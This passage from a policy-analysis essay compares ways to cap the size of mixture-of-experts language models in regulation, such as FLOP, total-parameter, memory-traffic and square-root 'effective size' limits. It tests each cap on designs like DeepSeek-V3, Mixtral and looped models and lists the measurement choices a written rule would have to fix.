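Measuring traffic per machine avoids the division. The machine's total counts every byte once, however the operator batches requests. But larger batches still let the operator produce far more tokens from the same total. A cap on a machine's traffic limits the size of a service roughly as Aguirre's approximation from cluster speed does, and leaves the operator free to use any model. It also restricts how fast one line of reasoning can run on that machine, since the hardware must read the active weights for every step. The operator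 could get around that by spreading the model over more machines, until communication between chips becomes the bottleneck.

A per-token limit on memory traffic works under batching only if the traffic is calculated rather than measured. A regulator would specify a reference batch size, context length and number of bits per weight, then work out the traffic from the model's configuration file. With a batch of one, 4,000 earlier tokens and eight bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 would be rated at 36.9 GB per token however many customers it served. But the regulator would lose the benefit of direct measurement, and nearly all of the 36.9 GB comes from reading the active parameters, so the rating would nearly duplicate the active parameter count. With a reference batch of 1,024, the rating would be 0.9 GB per token and would mainly reflect total parameters and context.

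## Caps that combine two measures

A calculated memory traffic rating mostly reflects either active or total parameters, so a regulator who cares about both can limit the two counts directly instead. The regulator can set a separate limit for each and require a model to meet both, or combine the counts into one "effective size", meant to be the size of a dense model with the same ability, and cap that.

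### A limit on FLOPs and a limit on total parameters

If a rule used DeepSeek-V3's values as its limits, a model could do at most 73 billion FLOPs per token in computations with its weights and store at most 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2 would exceed only the parameter limit, and Nemotron 3 Ultra only the FLOP limit.

Engineers already work under similar constraints, because memory limits total parameters and the inference budget limits active parameters. To get the best model within both limits, Liew and colleagues recommend making the core of the model as large as memory allows, then raising the top-k until the inference budget runs out. A developer under a paired cap could do the same and would end up close to both limits.

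Fixing both active and total parameters still leaves developers some room to improve a model through better design. Liew's group trained six small models with about 33 million parameters each, 6 million of them active, and varied their shape and number of experts. The worst was a deep, narrow model with 103 experts per layer. Its loss was 2.7% higher than that of the best, which had 43 experts and a wider core. Under the group's fitted scaling law, making up that difference would take about 1.7 times as many active and total parameters. Experienced developers probably avoid the worst shapes already, so they would gain less from better design than this figure suggests.

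### What the pair stops

The limit on total parameters stops a developer from adding experts. Extra experts take more memory but hardly any computation, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes, so a FLOP cap alone would restrict the total only if the number of experts were fixed. In the designs that Wan and colleagues tested, which use eight of 288 experts, the total can't exceed about 32 times the active count, but a developer under a FLOP cap could include more than 288 experts.

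The limit on total parameters also stops a developer from adding an ever larger lookup table, if the rule counts the table's rows as parameters. A developer can still replace some experts with a table. DeepSeek's Engram improved a 27-billion-parameter model this way without changing its total parameters or FLOPs, so the two caps together do not prevent a developer from using a table, although they limit its size.

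Weight reuse adds FLOPs with every loop, so a model at the FLOP limit can't add loops unless it uses fewer weights in each one. By the formula of Schwethelm and colleagues, running half the weights twice for each token is worth about 0.69 times as much as running the full set once. A developer would normally do better to use different weights, and the pair of caps leaves plenty to choose from, since 671 billion parameters is 18 times what the FLOP limit lets a token use. Looping might still be worthwhile for reasoning, where looped models do relatively well. The FLOP limit also covers running parallel copies of the model and raising top-k, as long as the count includes all the computation behind each token.

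### What the pair leaves open

Neither limit restricts how many tokens a model generates. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so it would meet any per-token cap that DeepSeek-V3 meets, even though it writes long chains of reasoning and is much better at competition mathematics.

Both counts also exclude external document stores. However, passages retrieved from them lengthen the context, so a rule that counted attention over the actual context would restrict retrieval as well as a user's own long documents.

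When a service runs several models under one name, each model can meet both limits even if together they exceed them. The combined cap therefore needs a clause that adds up the total parameters of every model the service could have chosen, as a cap on total parameters alone does. It also needs a clause that adds up the FLOPs of all the models that contribute to the same token.

Better training is the hardest of these to address, because a developer can train the same design for longer, on cleaner data or with better methods without changing either number. Sparsity itself helps the developer somewhat, because an MoE model can train on more tokens than a dense one with the same total parameters and training compute, the setting of *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025). If Ansari's threefold improvement per year continued for three years, a model within the same two limits could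 reach performance that had once taken 27 times as much training compute.

### The square-root rule

The merged formula that developers and commentators often quote is the geometric mean of the two counts:

effective size = √(active parameters × total parameters)

The geometric mean rule has an informal origin, and its earliest trace appears to be a 2024 Stanford talk by Albert Jiang, a scientist at Mistral AI. Class Central's *Demystifying Mixtral of Experts* confirms the talk's subject and speaker. Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), an automatic summary of the talk, lists the geometric mean as a good rule of thumb for a model's capability but warns that it depends on training quality and token efficiency. The summary gives no derivation or data, garbles several names, and does not make clear whether Jiang proposed the rule or was answering a question about it. At least one online calculator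 now applies the formula without the warning.

The rule gives an effective size of about 25 billion parameters for Mixtral 8x7B, 158 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 227 billion for Mistral Large 4, a later model from Mixtral's developer. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, stays at 405 billion.

Giving active and total parameters equal weight, by taking the square root of their product, is reasonable for small models. In the earlier calculation from Liew's law, a tenfold increase lowered the loss by 6.2% for total parameters and 5.5% for active parameters, which corresponds to weights of 53% and 47%. But Zhao and colleagues needed three further factors, including the amount of training data, to predict the loss of their models, and the square-root rule includes none of them.

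The predictions can be compared with dense models that perform about as well:

| MoE model | Effective size by the rule | Dense model with similar results |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 3.9B | 6.1B |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6.7B | 7B |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25B | 70B (Llama 2) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 158B | 405B (Llama 3.1) |

(The Mixtral comparison comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and the one for DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeekMoE is an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters.)

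The rule underestimates all four MoE models. It also wrongly puts Llama 3.1 405B far ahead of DeepSeek-V3, which did at least as well in DeepSeek's tests.

Differences in training probably explain much of this. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 each came out about five months after the dense model in the table, from a different company with different data. At a threefold improvement per year, five months account for a factor of about 1.6. DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral match dense models 2.6 and 2.8 times their effective size, so dividing by 1.6 leaves factors of about 1.6 and 1.8. These are close to the factor of 1.6 for Ling-mini-beta, whose developers trained both models on the same data. The rule may therefore underestimate the effective size of MoE models even when training is equal, though DeepSeekMoE does not fit that pattern and there are only four comparisons.

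The errors would matter in a legal cap because developers could choose a mix of active and total parameters for which the formula gives too low a figure. A cap of 158 billion on effective size would allow a dense model with 158 billion parameters, which does 4.3 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3. It would also allow a model with 10 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion in total. Separate limits on active and total parameters would forbid both models.

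An effective size also depends on whether it represents serving cost or capability, so a regulator couldn't use one figure for both. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a model with 8-way sparsity costs about as much to serve as a dense model half its size when it generates text with a short context. If that model stores eight times as many parameters as it uses, the square-root rule puts its capability at that of a dense model about a third of its size.

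### Sparsity as a multiple of training compute

Another way to combine the counts is to estimate how much training compute sparsity saves. Forecasters in online discussions of model sizes have estimated that, to reach the same loss, a dense model would need about three times as much training compute as a model that uses one in eight of its experts, and about six times as much as a model that uses one in 30. They read both figures off plots by Abnar and colleagues, whose text contains no such multiplier.

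The forecasters' figures can be checked against the scaling law that Abnar's group fitted. For a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the largest in the study, the law predicts that the best dense model has about 2.5 billion parameters and trains on about 67 billion tokens. It also predicts that an MoE model in which each token uses one expert as large as the dense model's feed-forward block reaches the same loss with 3.5 times less compute if it has eight experts per layer, and 6.4 times less if it has 30. The leverage law of Tian and colleagues gives factors of 3.6 and 7.0 at 10²² FLOP. The forecasters' figures are therefore a reasonable summary of experiments at this scale.

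They also resemble the square-root rule. Under Abnar's law, the two MoE models are equivalent to dense models trained on the same data with 3.4 and 6.3 times as many active parameters. Because attention always runs, the models store 6.25 and 23 times as many parameters as they use, so the square-root rule gives factors of 2.5 and 4.8. The rule's factors are again lower, but the gap is smaller than in the comparisons between companies.

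Extending the multiplier to a model like DeepSeek-V3 is much less safe. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study. Using one expert in 30 also means 96.7% sparsity, and Abnar's group fitted the law only on models with up to 95%. The law clearly breaks down at large budgets. Its lowest possible loss is 1.40 for a dense model, however large the model or its dataset, and 1.20 for a model using one expert in 30. Under the law, no amount of compute would let a dense model match a sparse model with a loss below 1.40, so the multiplier would be infinite.

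The saving also applies to compute, not data. In the calculation above, the two MoE models still need 50 to 54 billion training tokens, compared with 67 billion for the dense one. A developer who runs out of fresh text has to repeat data, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models overfit more to repeated data than dense ones do. Its models had 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. A multiplier measured on fresh text may therefore be too high for the largest training runs, which are the most likely to repeat data.

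A sixfold multiplier would make DeepSeek-V3 equivalent to a dense model of about 220 billion parameters. The square-root rule gives a lower figure, and both are well below the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Test designs under each cap

The table below applies each cap to six designs, with the limits set to DeepSeek-V3's values. The looped model is Geiping and colleagues' model, run with 32 loops. The last design is a hypothetical version of DeepSeek-V3 with a trillion-parameter lookup table and seven routed experts per token instead of eight. Using one fewer expert leaves room under the FLOP limit for the lookup table's arithmetic.

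| Design | Active parameters (37B) | FLOPs per token (73B) | Total parameters (671B) | Weight traffic (37 GB) | Effective size (158B) | FLOPs and total together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | pass (13B) | pass (26B) | pass (47B) | pass (13 GB) | pass (25B) | pass |
| DeepSeek-V3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Mistral Large 4 | – | – | – | – | fail (227B) | fail |
| Llama 3.1 405B | fail (405B) | fail (810B) | pass (405B) | fail (405 GB) | fail (405B) | fail |
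| Looped model | pass (3.5B) | fail (100B) | pass (3.5B) | fail (50 GB) | pass (3.5B) | fail |
| Large lookup table | pass (34B) | pass (68B) | fail (1.67T) | pass (34 GB) | fail (239B) | fail |

(FLOPs exclude attention over the context. Weight traffic is for a token processed alone, at one byte per weight. Dashes mark results that Mistral Large 4's effective size does not determine by itself.)

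A model with at most 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters has an effective size of at most 158 billion. Mistral Large 4 has an effective size of 227 billion, so it must exceed at least one of these limits.

Together, the two caps exclude both the looped model and the large lookup table, which no single cap in the table does. The looped model would also pass the traffic cap if the hardware kept the repeated block on the chip, because the model's other weights take up only 2 GB.

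The pair of limits also excludes models that are no more capable than the ones it allows. It excludes Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 performs at least as well, and Geiping's looped model, which is far weaker than Mixtral. A regulator could reduce such cases by exempting models below some total size from the FLOP limit. But Geiping's model is a small early example, and the exemption would reopen the loophole for anyone who learned to loop weights more effectively.

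### What a written rule must specify

A limit such as "37 billion active parameters" is not yet a rule that an inspector can apply, because several choices change the measured number while the model stays the same:

| The rule must specify | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Which parameters count | DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total, or 682.5 billion with its add-on module |
| Maximum or average | LongCat-Flash uses up to 31.3 billion active parameters per token, or 27 billion on average |
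| The top-k setting | DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters with eight routed experts, or 57 billion with 16 |
| Context length | DeepSeek-V3 does 73 billion FLOPs per token with no earlier tokens, or 713 billion with 128,000 |
| Batch convention | DeepSeek-V3 reads 36.6 GB of weights for a token alone, or 0.65 GB per token in a batch of 1,024 |
| Precision | DeepSeek-V3's active weights take 37 GB at eight bits each, or 18 GB at four |

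Which parameters are counted matters most for small models. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) includes an MoE model with 297 million parameters and counts 108 million of them as active. By the paper's formula, 82 million of those active parameters are in the input and output embeddings, and the input half does no arithmetic. The count also includes two experts in every MoE layer, even when the router gives one of them a weight of zero. The paper warns that its active counts do not put the FLOPs of dense and MoE models on an equal footing.

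Batch and precision matter mainly for memory traffic. A rule that limits traffic could use Erdil's formula to calculate how many experts a reference batch reads. For the pair, a rule only needs to count weights instead of bytes, count every operation equally regardless of number format, and specify whether padding and dropped tokens affect the total.

For example, a rule could count each trained parameter once across all the models a service can choose from. It could also count the operations needed for one output token with 4,000 earlier tokens in context, at the highest top-k the operator's software permits, using whichever form of attention takes fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3 with its top-k locked at eight would be rated at 671 billion parameters, or 682.5 billion if drafting modules count, and 93 billion FLOPs per token. A limit of 73 billion FLOPs per token, based on a count for DeepSeek-V3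 that leaves out the context, would therefore forbid DeepSeek-V3 under this rule.
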